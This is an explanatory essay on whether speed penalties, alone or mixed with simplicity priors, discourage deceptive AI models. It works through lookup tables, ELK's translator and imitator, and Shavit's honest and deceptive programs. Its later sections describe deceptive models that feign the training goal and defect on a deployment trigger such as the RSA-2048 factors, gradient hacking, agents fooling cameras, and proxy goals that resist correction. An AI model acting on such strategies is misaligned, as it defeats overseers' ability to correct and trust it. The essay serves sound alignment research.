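Shah noted that the table could be smaller than expected. In a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results, it only has to store the best sequence of actions, so a task of 100 moves takes 100 entries. If chance decides between two outcomes after every move, there are up to 2^100 possible histories, about 10^30, which is too many to store a move for each. Even then, Shah thought a program could store answers at a higher level, for example by identifying the task and then running a ready-made policy for it.

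Hubinger's counterexample was finding the lowest point of a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill, works on such functions with the same short code. Hubinger said he would be surprised if anything were faster across all of them. He thought that even for a large finite set, finding the right entry in a huge table could take longer than going downhill. Shah agreed about infinite sets but pointed out that any real program receives only finitely many inputs. He guessed that the fastest program would combine very good rules of thumb.

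Whether a speed penalty favours lookup tables depends largely on how quickly lookup slows down as the table grows. Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, estimated that lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. A learning algorithm's running time would be constant at first, but would eventually grow logarithmically too, because a network of fixed size can learn only a limited number of tasks. If he is right, neither program has a lasting advantage in speed, and the learning algorithm has the advantage of being shorter.

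Carauleanu argued that even a hash table slows down as it grows, because its entries eventually collide. Christiano gave a simpler argument in a comment on the post. A program normally needs at least n + m operations to read an n-bit input and write an m-bit answer. Since n bits can distinguish at most 2^n inputs, a table with more entries eventually needs longer inputs, which take longer to read. This growth is very slow, since a thousand times as many entries need only about ten more bits of input.

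A lookup table may not have to read the whole input. Christiano mentioned query complexity, which counts only the input bits a program examines, as a more extreme measure of speed. A table can tell a million random 64-bit inputs apart by reading only about 20 bits of each, while a rule that depends on every bit has to read all 64. The table is faster under this measure because it ignores bits that matter for new inputs.

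### Unrolled loops and bouncing spheres

*Musings on the Speed Prior* describes two shortcuts, besides memorising answers, that a time penalty encourages. They are harder to notice than memorisation because the resulting programs work on many new inputs.

One way to shorten a program's running time is to replace a loop with repeated copies of its contents, which programmers call unrolling. Suppose a program adds up lists of numbers, and every list in training has 100 entries. A loop that checks after each addition whether any numbers are left takes 200 steps. A program with 100 separate addition instructions needs no checks and takes 100 steps. It gives the correct total for any list of 100 numbers, including lists that were not in the training data, but it leaves out every number after the 100th in a longer list.

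The other shortcut is to leave out work that training rarely requires. Hubinger imagines perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. In the training data, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A simplicity prior favours one procedure that handles collisions between any two spheres, because restricting it to neighbours would take extra code. A speed prior favours the restricted version. With 1,000 spheres there are 499,500 pairs to check, but if each sphere has ten neighbours, only 5,000 pairs are neighbours. The restricted program does about a hundredth of the work and makes few mistakes in training. Once the spheres start to mix, it misses collisions between spheres that began far apart.

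### How large the time penalty can be

To illustrate how much weight on speed is too much, suppose the training data contain one million cases, each with a 64-bit input and a one-bit answer. A lookup table takes 65 bits per case, or 65 million bits. If its entries are sorted by input, a binary search, which halves the remaining entries with each comparison, finds the right one in about 20 comparisons. Each comparison takes up to 64 steps, so a lookup takes up to about 1,280 steps. Suppose also that a general rule for the same data takes 2,000 bits and 5,000 steps.

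A penalty on time alone selects the table, which is almost four times as fast. Under a linear mixed prior, the rule costs 2,000 + 5,000λ and the table costs 65,000,000 + 1,280λ. The rule therefore wins if

λ < (65,000,000 − 2,000) / (5,000 − 1,280) ≈ 17,500 bits per step

The numerator is the number of bits the rule saves, and the denominator is the number of steps the table saves. If the rule were also faster than the table, it would win for any λ. The next table shows how the limit changes with the amount of data and the speed of the rule, with the rule's length fixed at 2,000 bits.

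| Stored cases | Lookup time | Rule's running time | Upper limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 640 steps | 5,000 steps | about 14 bits per step |
| 1 million | 1,280 steps | 5,000 steps | about 17,500 |
| 1 billion | 1,920 steps | 5,000 steps | about 21 million |
| 1 million | 1,280 steps | 50,000 steps | about 1,300 |
| 1 million | 1,280 steps | 5 million steps | about 13 |

More data raises the limit almost in proportion, because each case adds 65 bits to the table and nothing to the rule. A slower rule lowers the limit, and a thousandfold increase in data roughly offsets a thousandfold increase in the rule's running time.

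These limits are too generous because they assume a table that stores the inputs. The million answers contain only a million bits in total, and with a suitable hash function, a program can retrieve them without storing the inputs, using perhaps 1.2 million bits overall. The program returns meaningless answers for inputs outside the training data, but this doesn't affect its performance on the training data. If each lookup still takes 1,280 steps, the upper limit falls from 17,500 to about 320.

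This makes λ hard to set. Hubinger complains in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that many arguments for speed priors show only that a suitable one exists, which doesn't help if nobody knows how to find it. In this example, calculating the limit requires knowing the general rule's length and running time. Developers usually use machine learning because they don't have such a rule.

### Partly memorised programs

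Many programs lie between the general rule and the full table, and some of them win at much lower values of λ. The mixture of stored chess endgames and calculation was one example. In the illustration above, suppose one input makes up a tenth of all cases. A program could check for that input first and use the rule for everything else. The check takes 64 steps every time but avoids 5,000 steps in a tenth of cases, so it saves 436 steps on average. If the extra code and the stored answer take 100 bits, the saving outweighs the extra length once λ exceeds about 0.23.

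That kind of memorisation is harmless, because the program still contains the rule and gives the right answer on new inputs. It also depends on penalising average running time. If worst-case time is penalised instead, storing the common input increases the penalty, because the rare inputs then take 5,064 steps.

Shortcuts that replace the general method are more of a problem. A program that sums a list of 100 numbers can use a loop or write out every addition. If each addition instruction takes 10 bits, the written-out version takes 1,000 bits. If the loop takes 50 bits, writing out the additions adds 950 bits and saves 100 steps, so the loop scores better only when λ is below 9.5 bits per step.

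The limit for the spheres is lower still. Naming two spheres out of 1,000 takes about 20 bits, so a list of the 5,000 neighbouring pairs takes 100,000 bits. The list saves 494,500 checks, and if each check counts as one step, the general program scores better only when λ is below about 0.2. If the spheres start out in rows and are numbered in the same order, a short formula can replace the list. With a formula of 100 bits, the limit falls to about 0.0002. A λ that safely excludes a full lookup table may therefore be thousands of times too high to exclude a shortcut that takes few bits to write down.

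The choice between checking every pair and checking a fixed list is a little artificial, because programs that simulate many particles often sort them into small cells by current position and check only the nearby cells. This method works no matter how much the spheres mix. If it takes 15,000 steps, a fixed list of neighbours saves only 10,000 more. If that list needs 100,000 bits, the limit on λ rises to about 10. A speed prior therefore does less damage when a fast general method exists and training can find it.

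It isn't clear how often such methods exist. Hubinger notes that the central equation of the standard model of particle physics fits on a page, yet quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know many faster approximations, but he sees no evidence that nature uses them. A simplicity prior should therefore do better than a speed prior at fundamental physics. In defence of speed priors, he replies that much of what people want to predict is at a higher level. Living things, for example, evolved under pressure to save energy, and energy efficiency is closely related to speed, so a speed prior might be quite good at modelling them.

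### What counts as a step

The lookup table runs faster than the rule only if the machine can reach any stored entry quickly. On a machine that has to read its whole program, like those in Filan and colleagues' theorems, reading the table with a million cases takes at least 65 million steps, while the rule takes about 7,000 steps in all. A penalty on running time alone would then select the rule.

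An ordinary Turing machine can avoid this reading time if the table is in its instructions instead of on its tape. It then needs only as many steps as it takes to read the input. One commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that this counts every step as equally fast, even if the machine has to choose between millions of instructions. Lookup time grows with the size of the table if it is measured by the layers of gates needed to make that choice.

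The same commenter challenged Hubinger's statement that a strong penalty on circuit depth leads to a lookup table. A table with n entries has a depth of about log n, because gates can combine the entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A function that returns the last digit of its input has constant depth, so the penalty would favour it over the table. Checking whether a 64-digit string has an odd number of ones takes about 18 layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. The obvious table for a million such strings takes about 26, so depth alone would favour the rule here too. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function needs more than logarithmic depth, which he considered a very mild assumption for any realistic task.

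Physical limits also count against very large tables. The commenter proposed a prior based on how long a computation would take in a three-dimensional circuit, where wires take up space and signals take time to travel. The number of entries a signal can reach grows with the cube of the time available, so lookup time grows with the cube root of the table's size. If the need to remove heat limits how densely the gates can be packed, lookup time grows with the square root instead. For the table of 65 million bits, ignoring constant factors, the cube root gives a lookup time of about 400 and the square root about 8,000.

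| Machine | Table | Rule | Faster program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to stored entries, binary search | 1,280 steps | 5,000 steps | Table |
| Whole program read before it finishes | over 65 million steps | about 7,000 steps | Rule |
| Three-dimensional circuit, limited by volume | about 400 steps | 5,000 steps | Table |
| Three-dimensional circuit, limited by heat | about 8,000 steps | 5,000 steps | Rule |

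The last two rows assume that the parts of the rule's circuit lie close together, so its signals don't have far to travel. The claim that a penalty on time alone selects lookup tables is therefore true for the machines people usually have in mind, but not necessarily for every measure of time.

Shah had made a similar point in 2019, when he described a Turing machine that reads a circuit as its program and simulates the gates one after another. On this machine, running time is proportional to circuit size, so the fastest program is the smallest circuit. He first took this to mean that the two measures were much the same, but later withdrew the argument because the existence of one such machine doesn't show that it is typical.

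### Circuit size as a built-in mixture

A penalty on circuit size penalises every stored entry because the number of gates is itself a type of description length, as Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. Describing a circuit of 30,000 gates requires giving each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs, which takes about 32 bits per gate. The whole circuit therefore contains at most about a million bits of information, so a much smaller circuit couldn't store a million arbitrary answers.

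The obvious table, with a separate set of gates for each of the 500,000 or so inputs whose answer is 1, would take about 32 million gates. If the rule needs five gates for each of its 5,000 steps, it takes 25,000, fewer than even the best possible table of arbitrary answers. But not every rule converts to such a small circuit. A standard method turns a program of t steps into a circuit of up to about t² gates, which would be 25 million here. That is still smaller than the obvious table but much larger than a well-compressed one might be. More data would favour the rule in either case, because only the table's circuit has to grow.

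Circuit size thus counts both computation and stored information, in a fixed proportion that nobody has to choose. Hubinger thought this was the best way around the problem of setting λ. But the proportion may be wrong for preventing deception. He knew of no particular reason why it should be right, though he had no strong reason to think it was wrong either.

Penalising circuit size discourages storing answers, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of generalisation. Hubinger's own examples show that it still rewards leaving out work that training never requires. In one, a circuit checks pairs of spheres for collisions, and each pair needs its own gates, so leaving out the distant pairs makes the circuit about a hundred times smaller. Developers could lower λ in a mixed prior over programs until the general method won, but a penalty on circuit size has no equivalent parameter. Hubinger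 argues that the smallest circuit should at least handle collisions at new positions within each local region. A circuit also has no loops and accepts only a fixed number of inputs, so the smallest circuit that adds 100 numbers can't add 101.

### Diverse data and tests on new inputs

Hubinger doubted that the generalisation problem would be severe with diverse training data and a reasonable mixture of speed and simplicity. He also thought it unfair to compare speed priors with an ideal simplicity prior, which nobody can compute. His first argument depends on the mixture, because extra data help by making the lookup table longer, and a prior that penalises only time does not penalise length. In the illustration, doubling the data adds just one comparison, or 64 steps, to a lookup. The table would need about 2^78 entries before a lookup took longer than the rule, and there are only 2^64 possible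 inputs.

The data also have to include enough collisions between distant spheres. A million more examples of spheres hitting their neighbours would not rule out the program that checks only neighbours. A few distant collisions might not be enough either, since the program could store them as exceptions. At 100 bits each, 10,000 exceptions would add a million bits and raise the limit on λ from about 0.2 to about 2.2. Hubinger expected a circuit-size prior to select the general rule if the data contained substantial mixing.

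*Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, from July 2022, suggests testing during training whether programs generalise to various other sets of inputs, then favouring the fastest one that passes. One commenter objected that this doesn't address the main difficulty, because the speed prior will still favour something like a lookup table with just enough extra entries to pass the test.

The objection is correct for an ideal search over all programs. Adding 10,000 test cases to the table with a million entries makes each lookup about one step longer, so the table is still much faster than the rule. With a mixed prior, the test cases raise the upper limit on λ by about one per cent, exactly as 10,000 more training examples would.

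This argument is less convincing for ordinary training, because something has to supply the table's extra entries. If developers keep the test answers out of the training data, a table filled with guesses for 10,000 yes-or-no questions has a 2^(−10,000) chance of getting them all right. Developers could start with a high λ and lower it until a program passes. If they try 100 settings and learn only whether each one passed, they get at most 100 bits of information about the answers, far too few to fill in 10,000 entries. Used this way, the tests can help developers find a suitable λ, but they can't make a pure speed prior select the rule.

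Test sets also detect only the failures they cover. A program that checks only neighbouring spheres will pass any test in which the spheres stay near their starting positions. The post's suggestion to use several different test sets is therefore important, but developers would have to guess which conditions might change after training.

A more general argument in the comments is that some loss of generalisation is unavoidable. If neural networks generalise because they favour simple functions and the world is also simple, any other prior would generalise worse the further it moved from simplicity. One caveat in the discussion is that the prior behind universal search also works in theory. Filan and colleagues' bounds support this caveat, but they rely on a logarithmic time penalty, under which the greater speed of the table with a million cases reduces its penalty by only about two bits.

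## March and April 2022: The case for and against mixing speed with simplicity

Lookup tables have long descriptions, so proposals for using speed against deception usually penalise description length too. In March 2022, Hubinger objected in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that this can bring back the problem speed was meant to solve, because the deceptive model might be shorter than the honest one and any prior that counts length favours a shorter model. In April, Shavit argued that a mixture with enough weight on speed would still favour the honest model. He and Hubinger had discussed the question at length but still disagreed.

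### The translator and the imitator

Hubinger's main example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano and two colleagues. They imagine a diamond in a room with a camera. A model called the predictor takes the first part of a video from the room and predicts the rest. Another model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is trained only on questions that people can answer with confidence.

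Two different reporters, a translator and an imitator, would do equally well in training. The translator reports what the predictor's state represents. The imitator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that. If a robber rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond and then steals the diamond, only the translator reports that it is gone.

The translator could be more complex than the imitator, although at first sight it seems both simpler and faster. The imitator needs a complete model of how people reason, and has to run it to answer even one question. But its length depends only on that model, while the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents the world as fields, the translator needs rules for getting from fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to solid objects. Christiano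 and his colleagues saw no obvious upper limit on how complicated such rules could become.

The translator can also become slow. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, answering almost any question might require looking at many of them. The report still presents penalising time as much more promising than penalising length. Many problems take exponentially long to solve, so an imitator that reasons as well as it can could always benefit from more time, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But this helps only if the training questions are hard enough, and hard in the right way, since an encrypted message, for example, could defeat the translator as well as the imitator.

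Hubinger thought the plan failed because of the translator's length. Once the prior penalises length enough to exclude lookup tables, the translator's extra length counts against it again. Suppose the imitator is one million bits long and runs for ten million steps, while the translator is three million bits long and runs for two million steps. The prior favours the translator if λ is above 0.25. If the translator needs 81 million bits, λ has to be above 10, which may be high enough for the prior to favour memorised shortcuts again. Hubinger had found many extra penalties that hurt the imitator more than the translator, but none that worked without a simplicity term. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a race that the imitator could win unless someone adjusts the mixture very carefully.

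Adjusting λ may not be enough. In early 2022 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a contest for better ways to train the reporter and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gave only honourable mentions to several kinds of proposal that fail if the imitator is both much simpler and much faster than the translator. In that case the imitator has the lower penalty for every value of λ.

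Hubinger applied the same objection to deception. He accepted that a deceptive model must spend time deducing that it should do what training rewards. But he argued that once the prior also counts length, it is very hard to know whether the time an honest model saves makes up for its extra length. His two other objections, about models that store conclusions between runs and models that search for their own algorithms, matter more as tasks get harder. He doubted that speed priors alone could solve such problems, but he thought that favouring speed more would probably make models safer, though they might perform somewhat worse.

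### Shavit's three programs

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* starts from the premise that training a neural network already favours simplicity, so in practice a speed penalty never acts alone. To see what the combination favours, Shavit compares three idealised programs that differ in how they get their goal. Each uses the same search procedure, which proposes actions, simulates their results and keeps the one that scores best on that goal. Each also knows that it is in training and that there is a world outside, because Shavit assumes this knowledge helps with the task.

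The fast honest program stores a function that takes the current task and returns a goal that fits the training objective. It then searches for actions that achieve this goal.

The simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, like the model in Hubinger's talk whose goal is gold coins. It treats the current task and the outside world as one large problem, so in every run, before it can start the task, it has to work out why it should do well in training and what the task rewards.

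The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. In Shavit's example, the test is whether the program has seen the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew. The program pursues the training goal until it sees the factors, and then switches to its own goal. Developers can't trigger the switch during training because they don't know the factors.

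| Program | What it stores | What it works out in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A function that returns the training goal | How to achieve that goal |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest goal, and code that joins the task to the outside world | Why it should do well in training, what the task rewards, and how to achieve that |
| Fast deceptive | The honest program's function, the simplest goal, and a test for deployment | Whether training is over, and how to achieve the training goal |

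Real models would be much messier, but Shavit thought that extreme cases could reveal smaller pressures in ordinary training. Suppose a model directly pursues a goal that fits the training data perfectly, and a slightly simpler goal fits slightly less well. Training might push the model towards the simpler goal, and the model could make up the lost accuracy by pretending to pursue the original one. If the honest program beats both deceptive programs, training should not push the model this way.

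The lengths and times can be written as sums, as in the table below, where capital letters stand for bits and small letters for steps. The honest program's function takes O bits to store and o steps to run. The simplest goal takes G bits, the code that joins the task to the outside world takes J bits and j steps, and the test for deployment takes D bits and d steps. Working out what the task rewards takes r steps, and planning about the outside world takes w steps. The shared search procedure and knowledge take C bits, and searching for actions on the task takes s steps.

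| Program | Description length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | O + C | o + s |
| Simple deceptive | G + J + C | j + r + w + s |
| Fast deceptive | O + G + D + C | o + d + s |

The fast deceptive program is G + D bits longer than the honest one and d steps slower, so it is less probable than the honest one under a simplicity prior, a speed prior and every mixture of the two. This is Christiano's argument about the smallest circuit, applied to a simpler setting. Here, the parts that are unnecessary for training are the test and the unused goal.

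Shavit admits that the honest program has only a narrow advantage. If the simplest goal and the test together take 50 bits, an ideal prior makes the honest program at least 2^50 times as probable. But 50 bits would fit into four 16-bit weights of a network that may have billions, and it isn't clear that real training would reliably remove something so small.

### The lower limit on λ

The simple deceptive program is a more serious rival because it may be shorter than the honest one. If it isn't, the honest program wins at any exchange rate. If it is, the honest program has the lower penalty only when

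λ × (j + r + w − o) > O − G − J

The bracketed expression on the left is the number of extra steps the deceptive program takes, and the right-hand side is the number of bits it saves. If it saves 100 bits and takes 1,000 extra steps, λ must be above 100/1,000, or 0.1 bits per step.

The choice between the two programs is very sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.2, the penalty for the extra steps is 200 bits, so the honest program is 2^100 times as probable. At λ = 0.05, the penalty is 50 bits, and the deceptive program is 2^50 times as probable. The next table gives the lower limit for other combinations, including Hubinger's two guesses for the saving in length, ten bits and ten thousand bits.

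| Bits the deceptive program saves | 10 extra steps | 1,000 extra steps | 100,000 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

λ also has to stay below an upper limit to avoid memorisation. That limit was about 0.2 for the list of neighbouring spheres, so four of these nine combinations would leave no suitable value of λ for that task.

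These limits apply to a linear time penalty. Under Levin's logarithmic penalty, the deceptive program would have to run 2^100 times slower before the penalty cancelled a 100-bit advantage in length. The original speed priors would therefore do almost nothing to exclude it.

Shavit's case does have an important advantage over the reporter example, where the imitator might be both shorter and faster. He has no doubt that the honest program is faster than the simple deceptive one, and if so, a high enough λ will always favour the honest program. He then reduces the condition to whether storing the training goal adds a larger penalty than working it out again, that is, whether O is greater than λr. (The post prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.) If the storage penalty is smaller, the honest program wins.

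He says that every term he drops favours the honest program. That is true of G, J, j and w, but not of o, the time it takes to run the stored function. A complicated goal might be slow to use even when the program doesn't have to discover it, as Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019. The honest program would lose its entire speed advantage only if using a stored goal took as long as working out the same goal from scratch and making plans about the outside world. That seems unlikely, but a slow stored goal would still raise the lower limit on λ.

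### Whether storing a goal is cheaper than working it out

Shavit expects storing a fact to add less to the total penalty than searching for it at most reasonable values of λ, although he calls this intuition vague. His main reason is that a search has to consider several wrong answers before it reaches the right one. For example, a blind search for a 20-bit fact may go through about a million candidates. Even if each takes only one step and λ is 0.001, the search adds up to about 1,000 bits to the penalty, compared with 20 for storing the fact.

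The knowledge that guides a good search also has to be stored. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, may have to examine a huge number of possible moves before it finds a good one. A neural network that suggests promising moves can greatly reduce that number, but it makes the program longer, and someone has to train it first. Shavit thinks this limits how efficiently a learned search can replace stored facts, and might keep the exchange rate within some natural range.

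He looks for evidence of this range in chess engines. Their developers act as an outer search that keeps finding better rules of thumb, which each engine uses in its own search during a game. Engines improve at a decent rate even on a fixed amount of computing power. Matching a few years of this improvement with computing power alone takes an exponential increase. Shavit cites work by Grace from 2013 for similar trends in other kinds of software.

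This is good evidence that stored knowledge can replace a lot of computation, but it doesn't show how many bits the knowledge takes. If 10,000 bits of chess rules save a million steps per move, storing them is worthwhile when λ is above 0.01. If the rules take ten million bits, λ has to be above 10. Chess engines also can't show what λ is, because that depends on how developers train the model. Shavit's "exchange rate" covers both the rate at which a program can swap bits for steps and the rate at which the prior weighs one against the other, and his argument depends on which is larger.

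Chess may also be a poor guide to what a deceptive model has to work out. Good chess rules take years to discover, while a model might learn what its trainers want by reading its instructions. In that case r could be a few dozen steps instead of a million. Shavit suggested measuring how long models take to re-derive a given fact, and thought researchers could do this with models close to those of 2022.

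The human brain is another example of a system with plentiful storage. Hubinger notes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that it can easily access an enormous amount of memory but is very slow at tasks it must do one step at a time. It should therefore favour stored answers over long calculations, much as a prior with a high λ would. People can do complex tasks, so a strong preference for speed is at least compatible with ability. It is much less clear whether this preference also makes people trustworthy, because human values may come from features that evolution built into the brain and that a neural network wouldn't have.

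### How strong the pressure for speed is in practice

Developers already have reasons to limit running time. Shavit considers a network that can run several times before it gives an answer. If they can afford T runs in total and allow k runs for each training episode, they can train on T/k episodes. Allowing one more run per episode reduces this by

T/k − T/(k + 1) = T/(k(k + 1))

With a million runs, going from 10 per episode to 11 reduces the number of episodes from 100,000 to about 91,000. The developers will do this only if the extra thinking time is worth more than the roughly 9,000 lost episodes.

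Longer thinking may also bring diminishing returns. Shavit cites a 2021 result by Jones that a program with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins only about two-thirds of the time in simple board games. He adds that new chips mostly do more work in parallel and don't complete a single chain of steps much faster, so long chains of reasoning should remain slow.

These are plausible reasons for developers to limit running time. But a limit differs from a penalty on each step. If a network may run ten times and the honest program needs only eight, a deceptive program can use the other two without penalty. To address this, Shavit suggests starting with a low limit and raising it slowly until the model performs well.

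He didn't think ordinary gradient descent could adjust the number of runs directly. A commenter pointed to an existing method that might do so. In this method, the network gives a probability of stopping after each run, and its final output is the average of the outputs from each run, weighted by these probabilities. Shavit replied that the later runs could produce larger outputs to make up for counting less in the average. The commenter wondered how easily the network could do that, since every run uses the same network weights. Shavit suggested that the network might learn to count its runs, but he wasn't sure.

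### Goals that don't separate from the search

The commenter who raised the most basic objection said that a trained model might not have a search procedure into which training can insert different goals. He thought much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing how to train general abilities without any goals mixed in. He also found the programs circular, since Shavit builds each learned search out of a smaller one that training would also have to find.

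Shavit answered that he didn't expect gradient descent to find anything like his three programs, which he had simplified to reveal trends. He thought his argument was stronger if a goal consists of a large collection of rules of thumb spread through the search, because such a goal takes more space. It would also be harder for a model to switch from pursuing the training goal to using it as a cover for another goal, because it wouldn't yet have the rules of thumb for the other goal. He added that the argument doesn't require a literal separation, because any model that searches needs some minimum amount of code and deception adds to it.

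The reply makes a sudden switch look less likely, but it weakens the comparison in the table, where C cancels out because it is the same for every program. If the search takes a million bits and differs by only 0.1 per cent between the honest and the deceptive model, the difference is 1,000 bits, ten times the saving in the earlier example. Shavit's argument doesn't determine which model that difference favours, and the commenter said he couldn't draw any conclusion from the argument until this was resolved.

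### Long goals and short pointers

Another commenter thought that the training goal might be too long to store. A capable model has to understand its environment to do the task, so it might be able to work out what its trainers want with little extra work. In the notation above, O could be very large and r close to zero, which is the worst case for the honest program.

Shavit replied that if the goal is so easy to find, the honest program can find it the same way. Its stored goal could be to find out what the environment rewards and do that. The commenter objected that wanting X takes fewer words to state as a goal than finding out what the environment rewards. A model that already has to estimate energy, for example, could reuse that code as part of a goal, and there's no reason why the training goal should be as easy to build from existing code.

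Shavit illustrated his view with a chatbot rewarded for pleasant customer service. An honest model whose goal is to do what people seem to want sees that customers want politeness and is polite. A model that wants paperclips first has to realise that it can't make many now, that it might make more later, and that it should therefore please its overseers. It then has to work out that they want politeness. Both models have to take that last step, so if it's easy for the deceptive model, it is just as easy for the honest one.

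This shows that the deceptive model is slower, but the difference may now be small. Suppose the deceptive model in the earlier example uses 950 of its 1,000 extra steps to find out what the trainers want and 50 to decide to do it. An honest program that stores the whole goal avoids all 1,000 steps but is 100 bits longer, so the mixed prior favours it when λ is above 0.1. An honest program that stores only a pointer to what the trainers want avoids just 50 steps. If the pointer makes it 20 bits longer than the deceptive program, λ has to be above 0.4. The pointer brings this threshold below 0.1 only if it adds fewer than five bits. Shavit expected a stored goal to be the most efficient choice when training is diverse enough to involve many different human values.

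The deceptive program may save fewer bits than this discussion assumes. One reader of *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* pointed out that the program also has to learn some pointer to the training goal in order to perform well on it in training. Carlsmith later made a similar point. If the pointer takes up most of the bits that the honest program's goal would, the lower limit on λ could be very small.

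The commenter who worried about long goals eventually agreed that a deceptive program must be either slower or more complex than the honest one. That rules out a deceptive program that is both faster and simpler, but a slower but simpler one can still score better than the honest one if λ is too low.

### Speed, generality and the cameras

In another exchange, one commenter thought that speed, simplicity and generality (working well on new inputs) trade off against one another, so a program that is both simple and general usually has to be slow.

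Shavit agreed that a pure speed prior fails but thought that some loss of generality was worthwhile. Given the same amount of time, a program that plays Go by abstract reasoning alone plays much worse than one that has learned good rules of thumb. Such rules are a step towards a lookup table, but they're useful on positions the program has never seen. The commenter agreed that a limited computing budget can make a specialised program the better choice, but he worried that it would be less likely to work when the inputs changed. Shavit's reply doesn't remove that worry, because the rules of Go stay the same after training, whereas developers may use an AI system in conditions that its training never covered.

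The argument also doesn't cover every model that misleads people. A commenter described an agent that developers train to keep diamonds safe. The agent learns that the developers check on the diamonds through cameras, and it will fool the cameras if it gets the chance. The commenter couldn't think of a speed prior that would reassure him about such an agent. Shavit accepted that his argument didn't apply, because the agent would be doing what training had rewarded all along rather than secretly pursuing a different goal.

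Such an agent is an honest model that generalises badly, by the definition used in this debate. It resembles the imitator in Hubinger's example, because both produce what people will believe about the diamond. Making the cameras show a diamond may take less computation than keeping the diamond safe. If so, a time penalty would favour the agent that fools the cameras.

### Early goals and bad proxies

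Shavit accepts that a model could still become deceptive to protect a goal it acquired early in training. He expects a mixed prior to help even then, because the model would be slower than an honest one with the same performance, so the time penalty would keep pushing it to change.

A model that understood this would know that behaving well might not be enough to preserve its goal. It might try gradient hacking, which means behaving in ways that steer the updates to its weights, or it might leave information outside the network for its later versions to find. Shavit concluded that researchers should pay more attention to whether models could do these things. Gradient hacking could also preserve the fast deceptive program, which no mixture of speed and simplicity would otherwise select.

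Shavit was more worried about honest models with bad goals. A mixed prior can still select the simplest goal that performs well in training, and that goal may be a poor substitute for the intended one. His example is an agent that developers want to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it or switch it off. If a simpler goal produces the same behaviour on all the training examples, the agent may learn that goal and resist correction in a new situation. He therefore wanted researchers to look for training data on which the simplest successful goal also generalises as they intend, and thought they could start testing this experimentally.

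## 2022: What happens to the mixture as tasks get harder

A mixed prior excludes deceptive programs only if λ is above one limit, and excludes memorised programs only if λ is below another. Both limits depend on how long the programs run, so they move as tasks get harder. How they move depends largely on whether deception takes more extra time when the task takes longer. A value of λ that works on an easy task may fail on a hard one, and on some hard tasks no value works.

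### The usable range of λ

Suppose three programs fit the same million training cases, with the figures used earlier. The honest program follows the general rule, which takes 2,000 bits and 5,000 steps. The deceptive program does the task the same way, but its simpler goal saves 100 bits and its reasoning about training adds 1,000 steps. The lookup table takes 65 million bits and 1,280 steps.

| Program | Penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 100,000 |
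|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2,000 + 5,000λ | 2,050 | 7,000 | about 500 million |
| Deceptive | 1,900 + 6,000λ | 1,960 | 7,900 | about 600 million |
| Lookup table | 65,000,000 + 1,280λ | about 65 million | about 65 million | about 193 million |

The deceptive program has the lowest penalty at λ = 0.01, the honest one at λ = 1 and the table at λ = 100,000. The honest program wins whenever λ is between 0.1 and about 17,500, so developers who aimed for λ = 40 could be off by a factor of 400 in either direction and still get the honest program.

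Now suppose the general rule needs 5 billion steps per case. Storing the answers takes no more space than before, so the upper limit falls to about 65 million divided by 5 billion, or 0.013. If deception still takes 1,000 extra steps, the lower limit stays at 0.1 and no value of λ works.

If deception's extra time also grows, to a million steps, the lower limit falls to 0.0001 and the range reopens, from 0.0001 to 0.013. The new range doesn't overlap with the one for the easy task, so developers who had settled on λ = 1 would now get the lookup table.

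A short formula covers all these cases. Let B be the number of bits the deceptive program saves and E its extra steps, both compared with the honest program. Let M be the number of extra bits in the lookup table and R the number of steps it saves. A usable λ exists when B/E is less than M/R, or equivalently when

E/R > B/M

With a million stored cases and a saving of 100 bits, B/M is about 1.5 millionths. Deception's extra time must therefore be at least 1.5 millionths of the time the table saves, or about 7,700 steps on the hard task. A linear penalty adds the same amount for every step, but the range still depends on deception's extra time relative to the task.

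A commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argued that the computation needed to work out the training goal becomes relatively negligible as the model gets better at searching. If the deceptive program is also shorter than the honest one, this closes the range.

Harder tasks may also come with more complicated goals. Hubinger expects this to make honest models longer while deceptive ones stay about the same length, so B would grow. The table shows how the changes combine.

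| Rule's running time | Training cases | Bits deception saves | Extra steps for deception | Usable λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 to 17,500 |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 100 | 1 million | 0.0001 to 0.013 |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.01 to 0.013 |
| 5 billion | 1 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 to 13 |

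These ranges are all generous because they exclude only a table that stores its inputs. The compressed table of 1.2 million bits lowers the upper limit on the hard task from 0.013 to about 0.00024, and a shortcut that takes few bits to write down could lower it much further.

### What more data can do

If deception still takes 1,000 extra steps, about 7.7 million training cases would raise the upper limit on the hard task to 0.1, and more cases would open a range. But the number of cases has to grow in proportion to the rule's running time, and the developers have to run the rule on each case, so the computation for one pass through the data grows with the square of the running time.

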